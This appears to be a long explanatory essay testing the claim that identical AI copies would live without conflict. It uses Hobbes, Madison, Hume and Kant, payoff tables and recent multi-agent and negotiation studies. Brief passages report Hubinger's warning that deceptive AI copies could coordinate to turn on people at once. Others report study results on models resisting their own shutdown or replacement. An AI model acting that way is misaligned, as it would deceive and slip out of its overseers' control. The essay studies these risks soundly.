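# Could a society of identical AI systems be free of conflict?

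## What the claim says and what would count against it

Software is easy to copy, so a whole population of AI systems can run a single program. For example, a hundred robots could work a mine on the Moon with no people present, all running the same program but each with its own body, cameras and record of what it has done. Human miners might fall out over pay, rank or religion, but the claim is that these robots would have nothing to fall out over because they share one program.

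The harmony claim is that AI systems with the same program would live without conflict, because conflict requires agents with different goals. The objection is that identical agents can still conflict because something they need is scarce, because they fail to coordinate, or because they know different things. The question is also practical, since developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

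### The argument, premise by premise

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a program or model, with its own inputs and memory. Its objective is what its choices aim at. One can write an objective as a payoff for each outcome, with higher payoffs for the outcomes that the copy's choices favour.

1. Conflict needs incompatible ends.
2. A machine's ends come from its program.
3. The same program gives the same ends.
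4. Agents with the same ends do not have incompatible ends.

It follows that agents with the same program have no conflict.

Premise 4 is a substantive claim, though it is easy to leave out because it looks like a truism. If every robot's program contains the instruction "keep my battery full", all the robots have the same end in the sense that the same words describe it, but they cannot all have the last charged battery. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric goals, which two agents have when both want a prize that only one can win, from identical goals, which agents have only if they rank every outcome alike, as team-mates do who win the prize together or not at all. If "the same ends" means ends that are worded alike (an own-share objective), premise 3 holds but premise 4 is false. If it means ends that rank outcomes alike (a shared-outcome objective), premise 4 holds but premise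 3 is in doubt, because copying a program guarantees only the wording.

Scarcity means there is too little of something to meet every agent's need for it at once. It counts against premise 4, but only under the first meaning. If each robot instead aims at the colony's total output of ore, and only one battery is charged, the robots only have to work out which of them can make best use of it.

One objection to premise 1 is that the robots may have different information. Conflict here means agents acting to block, deprive or damage one another. Suppose one robot sees a crack in a tunnel roof and puts up a barrier, and another that has not seen the crack tears the barrier down to get the ore out. They are working against each other even though both aim at the same total. A defender of the harmony claim can answer that one message would clear up the mistake. This is a good answer when the robots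 can talk, have time to, and have reason to believe what they hear.

Coordination failure happens when agents reach a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, even though none opposes another's aim. It doesn't contradict any of the four premises. It counts against the claim only if "harmony" means efficient work as well as peace.

A simpler reason to doubt premise 2 is that two copies of a language model may get different instructions from different users and so pursue different goals, even though their weights (the numbers set during training) are identical.

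A definition of conflict can settle this dispute too easily. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for agents that fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, and "conflict" for agents with different goals that fail to cooperate. They count as conflict any outcome, among agents whose goals partly overlap, where some agent could do better without another doing worse. Under these definitions the harmony claim is true almost automatically, since agents with identical goals can only miscoordinate, and the two robots at the barrier are miscoordinating. This is a reasonable way to sort risks, but it doesn't help predict whether the barrier will stay up. Defining conflict by what the agents do to each other makes the harmony claim something we can test by observation.

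### Hobbes's bees and Madison's citizens

Thomas Hobbes took up much the same question in 1651, with insects in place of machines. *Leviathan* argues that people with no common power over them fall into war, and its seventeenth chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, deals with an awkward counterexample. Bees and ants live sociably with neither government nor speech, so why can't people? Hobbes gives six reasons:

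- Insects do not compete for honour and dignity.
- Among them "the common good differeth not from the private", so each serves all by following its own appetite.
- Lacking reason, they find no fault with the way others run the common business.
- They lack the art of words by which people make good look like evil.
- They cannot tell an injury from mere damage, and so take no offence while they are at ease.
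- Their agreement is natural, whereas people agree by covenant, and a covenant needs a power to enforce it.

The point about common and private good is almost the harmony claim. But several of Hobbes's other reasons attribute the hive's peace to things bees cannot do. A robot running a language model can find fault with a plan, propose another, and misdescribe both. Copies of such a model would therefore share only some of the bees' reasons for peace, and a defender of the claim has to argue that a common good is enough without the insects' incapacities. Hobbes gives some reason to doubt this. Earlier in the chapter, he describes a multitude who face a common enemy but disagree about how best to use their strength, so "they do not help but hinder one another". The cause at that point is a difference of opinion, and conflict over particular interests comes later, when the enemy has gone.

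In *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay defending the proposed American constitution, Madison considered making people alike as a policy for preventing faction. He defined a faction as a group of citizens whom some shared passion or interest sets against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He wrote that one could remove the causes of faction by destroying liberty, or by giving every citizen "the same opinions, the same passions, and the same interests". He judged the first remedy worse than the disease and the second impracticable. He argued that people reason fallibly and so reach different opinions, that self-love biases those opinions, and that unequal abilities lead to unequal property, which divides society into parties.

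Copying a program looks like the method of preventing faction that Madison ruled out. It does give every robot equal faculties, which removes one of his obstacles. It may well give them the same passions too, if the word covers whatever an agent's choices aim at. But opinions depend on evidence, and every robot has its own cameras. Interests depend on position. Madison called the unequal distribution of property the most common and durable source of faction, and a robot assigned to a rich seam is in a different position from one assigned to a poor seam, at least if each has its own output as its objective. Madison also rebuked "theoretic politicians" for supposing that equal political rights would make people equal in possessions, opinions and passions. It would be a similar mistake to infer from identical code that everything else is identical.

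### The claim applied to machines

The AI version seems to have no canonical text. People have put it in scattered forms, and the forms differ in what they assume.

A bare version of the claim appears in *Politics in an A.I. Society Without Humans*, a question on a worldbuilding forum. Humanity has died out, and the remaining robots, which run on separate AIs and share human emotions, work towards a common goal. The questioner wonders why they would bother with politics when they could avoid disagreement by avoiding different perspectives. The questioner attributes the peace to the common goal, doesn't mention a common program, and assumes that agents can choose not to see things differently.

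Brown (1998) made a related claim about a single AI, arguing on a mailing list that it has only one goal system and therefore no inner struggle between conflicting motivations. Another participant replied that many factors might feed into the AI's rules, and that its predictions would still be imperfect. Brown granted that the AI might lack a clear answer to a moral question, but held that it would not have more than one. Even if that is right, it does not carry over to the mine, because each robot there starts from different inputs and a hundred robots could therefore reach a hundred different answers.

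The most careful version of the claim, in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), concerns emulations, which are software models of particular human brains, close enough to do the same work. In Shulman's scenario, an operator saves an emulation in a known state and exhaustively tests copies of it, using staged situations and direct inspection of the software, to learn where their loyalties lie. The operator then runs as many copies as the work requires and deletes each after a limited time, before experience can change its values. Shulman argued that copies with stable and identical motivations could solve collective action problems (cases where all gain if all contribute, yet each gains by holding back) without any law to govern them.

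The claim depends heavily on its conditions. Shulman requires that copies consent to deletion, because values drift after copying, even if the copies start out identical. He also doesn't assume that copies start out caring about one another; the original has to arrange that. If an emulation that cares only about its own future selves creates two copies and cares equally about both, it has a reason to make them care equally about each other. Nobody has built the machines in this argument, but one can look for these conditions in machines that exist.

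Hammond and colleagues make the weaker suggestion that AI systems may be able to reason about one another more easily because developers now derive many of them from one base model. Predicting another agent's behavior makes it easier to work with that agent, but also to compete with it for a resource such as a battery.

### Reading a payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these differences precisely. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists every combination of choices and what each agent gets from it.

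Suppose two robots, A and B, must choose at the same time between a crate to the north and a crate to the south. Lifting either crate takes both robots. The north crate holds 10 units of ore and the south crate holds 6. Each robot's payoff is the total ore brought home, so their payoffs are equal in every outcome. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game.

| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
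| **A goes north** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes south** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both robots going north is an equilibrium, because a robot that switched alone would get 0 instead of 10. Both going south is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switched alone would get 0 instead of 6. The outcomes where the robots go in different directions are not equilibria, because either robot could do better by joining the other.

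Two robots in the habit of going south are therefore stuck, because neither can improve matters alone, although both would do better in the north. This is a coordination failure, and so is a split. Neither involves conflict, because no robot gains from the other's loss anywhere in the table. If a single charged battery replaced the crates, and each robot's payoff counted only its own charge, the robot that got the battery would receive 10 and the other 0. The numbers in a cell would no longer match, and each robot would have a reason to get in the other's way.

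Coordination failures also occur in simulations with language models. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower set of examples) two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned the American practice of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, the other an Indian practice of pulling to the left. Although the copies had a common origin and aim, their conflicting conventions kept them from clearing a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The model is old and forty runs are few, but the gap is wide.

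Miscoordination and conflict also call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, treats miscoordination as a fault that engineers can reduce with shared standards, conventions and error handling. It argues that conflict follows from the agents' own utilities, and that agents will drift towards it whenever it increases their payoff, regardless of their safety training. This last claim is strong, and it holds only to the extent that a system chooses whatever maximises its payoff. Still, a better radio link that gets two robots to the north crate won't give them a second battery.

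### Peace, efficiency and survival

A colony without hostility can still waste effort. The robots that always go south never obstruct each other, but they lose 4 units of ore on every trip. A colony can also perish without any hostility or waste. If the shared program mistakes a certain kind of ground for solid, all hundred robots will drive onto it, whereas a mixed fleet might lose only a few. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of populations that are too much alike. Societies with conflict can also last for centuries, as human ones have.

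Peace among copies is also weak evidence of how they would treat anyone else. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90 per cent of its own population. That loss would be a disaster for self-concerned individuals, but no worse than an ordinary day's deletions for a society of replaceable copies. The society with the least internal conflict might therefore be more willing to start a war.

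What would count against the harmony claim, then, is copies of one program acting to block, deprive or damage one another. Wasted ore would not, and neither would a collapse that came without any hostility. The defender owes something in return. If every clash between copies becomes proof, after the event, that their ends must have differed, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing about any colony. So whoever judges it has to settle what "the same" covers before looking at how the agents behave. For a given population the checks run in this order:

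1. Establish what is the same in the agents: program, instructions, memory, inputs.
2. Find out whether they want one outcome or each its own share.
3. If each wants its own share, ask whether identical reasoning makes them cooperate anyway.
4. If they want one outcome, ask whether they can fit their actions together.
5. Ask what happens when they know different things.
6. Test copies of one model in controlled games.
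7. Test copies of one model in long-running simulated societies.

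## Establish what is the same in the agents

When the program is a language model, "the same program" can mean several things. A developer writes training code and runs it on a lot of data to produce the weights. Whoever deploys the model adds instructions, and usually a role, a principal (the person or firm the agent serves) and stored memory. The model then computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

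A formula helps to keep these apart. Write θ for the weights, x for everything a copy has in front of it when it acts, and y for what it does. Then

y ~ p(y | x, θ)

which means that chance picks y, with probabilities that depend on the input x and the weights θ. Instructions, role, principal and memory all enter through x. Two copies with the same weights are certain to do the same thing only if their inputs match as well and the random draws come out alike.

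| Layer | What two agents share if it is the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The method of learning | The weights, since training starts from random numbers and may use other data |
| Weights | The probability of each response to any given input | The inputs |
| Instructions | The wording of the task | Whom "you" and "your" refer to |
| Role | The kind of job, such as selling | Who benefits from it |
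| Principal | Whose interests to serve | Beliefs about what those interests require |
| Memory | The record of the past | What each agent sees from now on |
| Random draws | The response, if weights and inputs match too | Nothing, until the inputs part |

Agents that share only their training code are alike in a weak sense, and if they come from separate training runs they may not be able to work together. Agents that share everything except their random draws are much more alike, but they can still act differently. Suppose two robots with the same weights and inputs reach a fork in a tunnel, and each independently goes left with probability p. They split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 per cent if p is 0.5 and 18 per cent if p is 0.9. This is a problem if they need to stay together, but it helps if they need to spread out.

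An operator can remove differences caused by randomness by fixing the random numbers. Differences in input are harder to remove, since no two robots in a mine, for example, have the same camera view. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a paper on measuring whether an agent stays the same over time, warns that even minor or irrelevant changes to a model's input can alter its behaviour unpredictably.

### One model on both sides of a sale

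Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees in late 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the answers went into a separate set of instructions for that person's agent. The agents then advertised and haggled in a chat channel without human intervention. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, including the real one, which had 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

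In a market where every agent ran on Opus, an employee called Celine was selling an old folding bike, and her agent suggested about $75. Rowan's agent, which had already told everyone it had up to $100 to spend, pointed out the repairs the bike needed and offered $55. They settled on $65. Suppose Celine would have accepted as little as $40 and Rowan would really have paid $100. The sale then creates $60 of combined gain, whatever the price. At $65, Celine gains $25 and Rowan $35. At $55, she would have gained $15 and he $45. Both lose their gains if there is no deal, but each extra dollar on the price moves a dollar of gain from Rowan to Celine.

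This conflict is very mild, and the copies keep none of the money, but they do have identical weights and opposed objectives. A defender of the harmony claim can reply that the instructions are part of the program, so these two agents were never running the same one. The claim would then cover only populations whose instructions and principals also match. That is a fair defense, and the narrower claim may apply to a hundred mining robots with one owner, but it excludes most of the settings where companies are likely to use copies of one model.

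Not every difference in instructions changes behaviour. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. These agents sold things for about $6 more, but the employees had also set asking prices about $26 higher. When Anthropic controlled for asking price, the effect of the aggressive instructions was not statistically significant, though a modest effect could have gone undetected with so few people. Still, what the employees wanted seems to have mattered more here than the bargaining style they asked for.

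An agent's role also affects how it behaves. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set up 9,840 negotiations between language models over the quantity and price of goods, in which the buyer knew what demand was likely to be and the seller did not. When one model played both parts, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. An equal split is not the natural benchmark, because the buyer knows more, but buyers had the same information advantage whichever company made the model, so the difference between 40 and 70 per cent must come from the models. Apparently some models tend to concede when selling and others when buying.

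But the results varied widely around these averages. The buyer's share ranged from 53 to 91 per cent among the Qwen models alone, and the patience that the prompt assigned to each side accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. Copies on opposite sides also waste time. Liang and Xu found that 98.9 per cent of all their negotiations, including those between different models, ended in agreement, but agreement took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Delay used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on how heavily it was penalised.

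In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the same agent was more willing to walk away when selling than when buying. The model GLM 5.1 closed every possible deal as a buyer, but only 90.2 per cent as a seller. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped less, from 99.8 to 96.5 per cent. So when two copies of the same model negotiate, the seller can walk away from a deal that the buyer would accept.

### How copies drift apart

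Suppose the hundred robots have the same weights, instructions and owner. On the first morning they differ only in location, but then each starts to keep its own record.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a record matters in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They put fifty agents, all running one Qwen model, into a simulated world with three social platforms and no task. Each agent had a fixed persona (a written character description) and a memory that it wrote for itself. Ten runs from the same starting point gave the agents different histories, though 32 of 37 measures of the society as a whole were stable. The researchers then saved agents partway through and swapped their memories but not their personas. On a set of personality measures, an agent with another's memory moved about 60 per cent of the way towards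 the other. Swapping the personas instead had slightly less effect. When the researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversations and restarted the world, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

This is good evidence that memory can matter as much as instructions, at least in one model. All twenty pairs in the swap involved the same strongly authoritarian character, and a less extreme one might have a weaker effect. The agents also had nothing to compete for, so although the copies became different, the experiment doesn't show that they became opposed.

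The content of an agent's memory matters more than its size. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared how much biased and neutral memories worsened models' use of software tools. Neutral memories did little harm, but biased ones did a lot in every model tested, even when they were only a small fraction of what the model retrieved. Agents can also produce such biases themselves. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising loses detail, and uses "goal drift" to mean an agent's movement away from its original instructions as biases build up in its memory. A robot might note that the north tunnel is better while the south pump is broken, shorten this to "north tunnel is better", and keep avoiding the south tunnel after someone mends the pump.

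An operator can limit the differences between copies by resetting them. Suppose each of a hundred robots has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of picking up a lasting change that matters, independently of the others. After thirty days without a reset, the chance that none has changed is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent. If the operator restores every robot each night, the chance is about 90 per cent on any given day, and a robot that has changed is back to normal by the next morning.

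A reset has to cover everything that has changed. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on agents that can modify themselves, restored an agent's original description of itself but left its accumulated memory in place. In one run, the agent's answers stayed nearly as far from the baseline as before. The leftover memory may explain this, but the results allow other explanations. Clearing the memory as well makes the inputs identical to those of an unaltered agent, so any remaining difference must be random, but it also erases whatever the robot had learned about the mine.

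Merging memories would keep what the robots had learned. Every robot could write to one log and read all of it, but an entry such as "my left wheel sticks" would be false for the other ninety-nine. A biased entry would also reach the whole colony. The developer could instead retrain the shared weights on what all the robots had recorded and install the result everywhere. The copies would be alike again, but they might all differ from the version the developer first tested. Merging and retraining make the copies resemble each other, but a reset also makes them resemble the original.

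### What a copy counts as itself

Copying an AI system along with an instruction such as "keep yourself running" does not settle what "yourself" refers to. If it means each copy's own process, two copies have reason to compete for the last free computer. If it means the weights, either copy can let the other have it and still follow the instruction, because the same weights will be running.

Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, is the individual. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. One is the model, but the philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves quite differently from one context to another. Another is the hardware, but successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip serves many conversations at once. A third is the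 virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these because he thinks too little connects one step of a conversation with the next.

Beckmann and Butlin defend the view that the individual is the virtual instance by pointing to how much information a model carries forward within a conversation. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by now, draws on 64,000 streams of information from earlier positions to produce the next piece of text after a hundred others. No such streams run between separate conversations, so on this view two robots with the same weights would be two individuals. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views on which the persona helps determine what the individual is.

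We can study whether models regard an identical copy as themselves, and whether this affects their choices, without settling the philosophical question. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences. The models called it "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in one particular way but did not say what the model should want. Versions trained to identify with their preferences called the identical deployment "me" in 83 per cent of answers, compared with 80 per cent for those trained to identify with their goal, 70 per cent with their weights, 39 per cent with their model family and 0 per cent with one running process.

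The training also changed how often the models approved their own shutdown and replacement by an identical deployment. The original models approved 47 per cent of the time, the weights versions 74 per cent, and the single-process versions 11 per cent. The weights versions' result favours the harmony claim, since a copy that counts the others as itself has less reason to compete with them for a place. But these versions were also less willing to be replaced by an unrelated model, approving 18 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the original models.

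Hao and Ho used multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so the results show only what the models say they would do. They also trained each version only once. In the office market, one agent announced that it was buying nineteen ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude", which implies that the buyer was someone else.

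### Superorganisms and clans

Writers on brain emulation expected copies to cooperate very closely. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and gives economic reasons why such groups might outcompete others. To keep values stable, he suggests running short-lived copies from a saved state, which would also raise output if the state came from the emulation's most productive hour. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, which self-interested emulations would try to escape. They would also limit how many copies they made of themselves, because too many would drive down their wages.

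The same method might even help rivals trust each other. Two states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, could send out joint inspection teams and regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version, so that no inspector took home secrets. Shulman's (2010) seminar talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument from emulations to intelligent programs in general.

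A copy might agree to deletion if it held a view Shulman mentions, that survival consists in psychological continuity, so that losing a day's copy is like forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Shulman notes that this concerns one's successors, whereas copies working side by side are more like siblings. He also warns that fierce competition could push emulations to adopt alterations that raise output at some risk to their sanity or values. Under such pressure, a superorganism may lose the stable values its peace depends on.

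In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations, which he calls ems. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a blog post about the book, explains that an em's clan is all the ems descended from the same human. Most of an em's companions would be clan members only slightly different from itself, or copies from other established clans, and Hanson expects ems to be more conformist and communal than people are now. But according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, conflict is one of the human features that em society keeps.

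Hanson's blog post *Cooperate or Specialize* describes a different sort of limit. He thinks that copies of one human have even stronger reasons to cooperate with each other than family members do, and that em societies would be wary of them for this reason. Modern firms and cities do without the extra cooperation that strong family clans can offer because they gain more from flexibility and specialisation. A clan of copies that favoured its own members could damage the firms and cities around it more than family clans do now.

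In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said he expected most advanced AI systems to be copies or near relatives of one another, because training a system costs so much more than running it. He thought they would therefore coordinate easily and rarely fail to reach bargains. He meant this partly as a warning, since systems that intended to deceive people could all wait and turn on them at the same moment. A critic replied that humans are also very alike and still fail to bargain, and that even identical systems could clash if they had own-share objectives. Hubinger granted that systems serving different people would have such objectives and that some risk of failed bargains would remain, but he expected it to be small. The bike sale fits both views, since the two copies had opposed aims but reached a deal within a few messages.

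### Clones, cells and cancer

Biology has a formula for when relatives should help each other. Hamilton's rule, which the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, says that natural selection favours an act of help when

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the extra chance that the recipient carries the same gene because the two share an ancestor. Suppose the helper loses 2 offspring and the recipient gains 3. Selection does not favour this help between full siblings, where r is ½ and r × b is 1.5, but it does between clones, where r is 1 and r × b is 3. Between clones, selection favours any help that gains the recipient more offspring than the helper loses. Some aphids live in colonies made up largely of clones and have soldiers that die defending the rest.

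A human body is a clone too. It grows from one cell, and nearly all its cells give up any chance of descendants outside it. But cells make mistakes when they copy their genes, and occasionally a mistake makes a cell divide when its neighbours don't. A cancer starts when that cell's descendants multiply at the expense of the others. Hamilton's rule still holds, because the mutant cell no longer shares the relevant gene with its neighbours. Bodies have defences against this. For example, damaged cells can destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't. Most importantly, each new generation starts from a single cell, which removes most of the differences that built up in the parent's body. Shulman's return to a saved state works similarly.

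The comparison is less useful for software than it seems. Relatedness predicts cooperation only where selection has shaped behaviour to spread the shared genes, and nobody trained Celine's agent to spread Claude's weights. Celine's agent shared all its weights with Rowan's, which gave them an r of 1, but it still bargained with Rowan's agent because that was its job. Market selection can even favour rivalry between copies, since customers will buy more of a model that gets them good prices.

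Mutation also works differently in robots. A cancer grows because the altered cell makes more cells like itself, but a robot that picks up a bad habit does not normally cause anyone to build more robots. But a robot can pass a bad memory to any robot that reads its notes, while a cell can pass a mutation only to its descendants. A colony of copies with a shared log may therefore be at greater risk from something like an infection than from something like cancer.

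## Check whether the agents want one outcome or each its own share

An operator who resets a hundred robots every night can keep them almost identical. Whether they have anything to fight over then depends on what their program has them aim at. Write x₁ for the number of deliveries robot 1 makes in a day, x₂ for robot 2's, and so on. A shared-outcome objective might be the total:

U = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

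An own-share objective might be:

Uᵢ = xᵢ

All the robots can run exactly the same code with either formula. But the i in the own-share formula stands for the robot running the program, so robot 7 aims at x₇ and robot 8 aims at x₈.

### What a common payoff rules out

The case for harmony is strongest when every robot aims to maximize the total, because part of it can then be proved. Suppose each robot picks one action from a finite list. Call the full set of picks a joint choice, and let U(a) be the total that joint choice a produces. There are finitely many joint choices, so at least one, a*, has a total that no other exceeds. If a single robot changes its pick, the new joint choice has a total of at most U(a*). That total is also the robot's own payoff, so the robot gains nothing by switching. The same holds for every robot, so a* is a Nash equilibrium.

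No robot can profit from another's loss. Moving from joint choice a to joint choice b changes every robot's payoff by the same amount, U(b) − U(a), so they all gain or all lose. Theft therefore has no purpose. If moving a battery from robot 7 to robot 8 raises the total, robot 7 gains as much as robot 8 and has good reason to hand it over. If the move lowers the total, robot 8 has no reason to want the battery. Threats are pointless too. A robot that breaks another's wheel for refusing a demand loses as much as its victim does, and the victim already had reason to meet any demand that would have raised the total.

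The proof assumes that the robots agree about which actions produce which totals. It also shows only that a* is stable once they reach it, and reaching it can be hard.

A common payoff also doesn't protect any particular robot. If scrapping robot 12 for parts would raise the total, scrapping it serves robot 12's own objective. No robot resists, so they are at peace, but it is the same kind of peace that Shulman's emulations have when they consent to deletion.

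Agents that rank outcomes the same way can still have different payoffs, and this matters when results are uncertain. Suppose one plan yields 6 deliveries for certain, and another yields 14 or none with equal chances. A robot that maximises the average total prefers the gamble, which averages 7. A more cautious robot, whose payoff is the square root of the total, prefers the certain 6, because √6 is about 2.45 and the gamble's average payoff is half of √14, or about 1.87. Both robots always prefer more deliveries to fewer, yet they disagree about which plan to follow. Two separately built robots with the same stated aim might disagree in this way, but copies of one program can't, because copying gives them the same payoff numbers as well as the same ranking.

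The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) reached a related result in *Reasons and persons*, where he asked when a theory of how to act fails in its own terms. He calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if no one had (quoted in Adams, 1989).

Suppose that a robot makes 2 fewer deliveries if it clears rubble from a track, but that this allows each of two robots to make 1.5 more. A robot that aims to maximize only its own deliveries leaves the rubble, because clearing it would lose the robot 0.5 deliveries whatever the other does. If both robots follow this objective successfully, neither gains anything. If both disregarded it and cleared rubble, each would lose 2 deliveries and gain 3. The own-share objective is therefore directly collectively self-defeating in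 this case. If both robots instead aim to maximize total deliveries, both clear rubble, because each robot that does so adds 3 deliveries and loses 2.

Parfit argued that a theory that gives everyone common aims cannot defeat itself in this direct way. The definition requires that following the theory is certain to produce a worse result than ignoring it. With a common aim this can't be certain, because agents who make the best joint choice are all following the aim successfully, since none could serve it better by acting differently. A worse result is still possible, as with the two robots in the habit of going south for the smaller crate.

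Adams also quotes Parfit's definition of indirect self-defeat, in which a person achieves their aims less well because they try to achieve them. This can happen with a common aim. A robot that stops to calculate how each turn will affect ninety-nine others may deliver less than one that fetches the nearest load. The calculation would waste time, but it would not give the robots a reason to obstruct each other.

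Own-share objectives need not be selfish. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, had already used the argument against everyday morality, which gives people special duties to those they are related to or responsible for. Parents who each put their own children first have different aims, however unselfish they are. Copies of a model that each put their own customer first also have different aims, as did the two that haggled over the folding bike in Anthropic's market.

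### Francis, Charles and Milan

Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, was surprised that intelligent people had treated the desire for happiness as a universal law because everybody has it. He argued that if everyone acted on that desire, the result would be the extreme opposite of harmony, because each person aims at something different, their own welfare. He illustrated this with Francis I of France, who pledged of the emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both wanted Milan, and they went to war over it.

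Charles and Francis could each have said that he wanted Milan for himself. Replacing "himself" with their names shows that they wanted different outcomes, since Charles wanted Milan to go to Charles and Francis wanted it to go to Francis.

We can test robots with the same substitution, by describing the possible outcomes by serial number, without "me" or "mine", and finding out how each robot ranks them. If robots 7 and 8 both rank "robot 7 has the battery" above "robot 8 has the battery", they share an objective on this point. If each ranks itself first, they don't, however much code they share. A shared objective can also favour one robot. If a hundred robots all aim to keep robot 7 charged, they have no conflict over who gets the battery. For language models, inferring the ranking from their choices is better than asking for it, because a model may not choose the way it says it would.

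Kant allowed that private aims may agree, but said such agreement is accidental and can't serve as a law. For example, two mining robots that each want their own share may work separate seams without conflict for months, until one seam runs out.

René Girard, a French literary critic, went further and argued that likeness causes rivalry. He held that people come to want things because someone they admire wants them, which makes that person a rival. Copies of a program already start with the same wants, but imitation could still make rivalry worse. A robot that reads in the shared log that others are hoarding batteries may start to hoard them too. But imitation makes agents rivals only if they want something they can't share, so it does no harm if one robot picks up another's desire for a high total.

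### One battery or two

Suppose robot A makes 6 deliveries a day with a charged battery, and robot B, which has a longer route, makes 4. A robot without a battery makes none, and neither can use a second battery.

| | One battery | Two batteries |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective: total deliveries** | Both want A to have it, for a total of 6 rather than 4 | Both want each to have one, for a total of 10 |
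| **Objective: my deliveries** | A wants it, for 6 rather than 0; B wants it, for 4 rather than 0 | Each wants one and gets it |

The robots' interests conflict in only one of the four cells, where each robot wants deliveries of its own and there is only one battery. Scarcity alone doesn't cause conflict, and neither does each robot wanting its own share.

In both cells on the right, each robot takes a battery and drives off to work, so the two look the same from outside. An observer who has only seen the colony with enough batteries can't tell which objective the robots have, and so can't predict what will happen when a battery fails. This is why some experiments vary scarcity.

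Two batteries are enough only because neither robot can use more than one. If a second battery let A make 6 more deliveries, A would want both. An objective such as "as many deliveries as possible" has no upper limit, so a robot that pursues it can always use more power if its body allows. A robot told to make 6 deliveries and then stop is much easier to satisfy. No number of batteries would satisfy two robots that each aim to make more deliveries than any other robot. Only one of them can come first, so B, which makes 4 deliveries to A's 6, has a reason to damage A even when both are fully charged. Hobbes thought that bees live in peace partly because they don't compete in this way for honour and dignity.

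Many objectives fall between "total" and "mine". Suppose each robot counts its own deliveries in full and the other's at a fraction s of their value. B then gets a payoff of 4 by keeping the battery, and 6s by letting A have it. It gives the battery up willingly if

6s > 4

so any s above two thirds is enough. (This is Hamilton's rule again, with concern for the other robot in place of relatedness.) Agents can therefore be fairly partial to themselves and still agree.

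But they agree here only because A makes better use of the battery. If B could also make 6 deliveries, it would compare 6 with 6s and prefer to keep the battery whenever s was less than 1. So the more alike two robots are in body and position, the closer s, their concern for each other, must be to 1 before they agree on who should have the battery. But robots that care about each other also have less at stake. At s = 0.9, having the battery is worth only 0.6 deliveries more to a robot than letting its twin have it, which would hardly justify even minor damage from a fight.

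### When a colony needs property

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, considered much the same cases as the table to explain why people have property at all. He first imagined that nature supplied everyone with everything they could want. There would be no point in calling anything mine, because if someone took it I could pick up another just as good. He then kept the shortages but imagined that everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, so that each person was "a second self to another". Here too, nobody would have thought of fences or contracts. *Justice and Property*, an extract from Hume's earlier *Treatise*, argues that rules of property become useful because people are in need and their generosity is limited. Both conditions hold only in the cell where the robots are opposed.

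As examples of partial abundance, Hume noted that people leave air and water in common, but that in some countries they own water and not land, because land is plentiful there and water is scarce. A lunar colony might likewise need rules about batteries but not about rock.

Hume's account of generosity also fits the robots that maximise the total. He wrote that I would not need to bind a generous neighbour with a promise, because he would help me unprompted unless it hurt him more than it benefited me. In that case, I would be the first to object. Similarly, B gives A the battery because A can do more with it, and if B could do more with it, A would turn it down.

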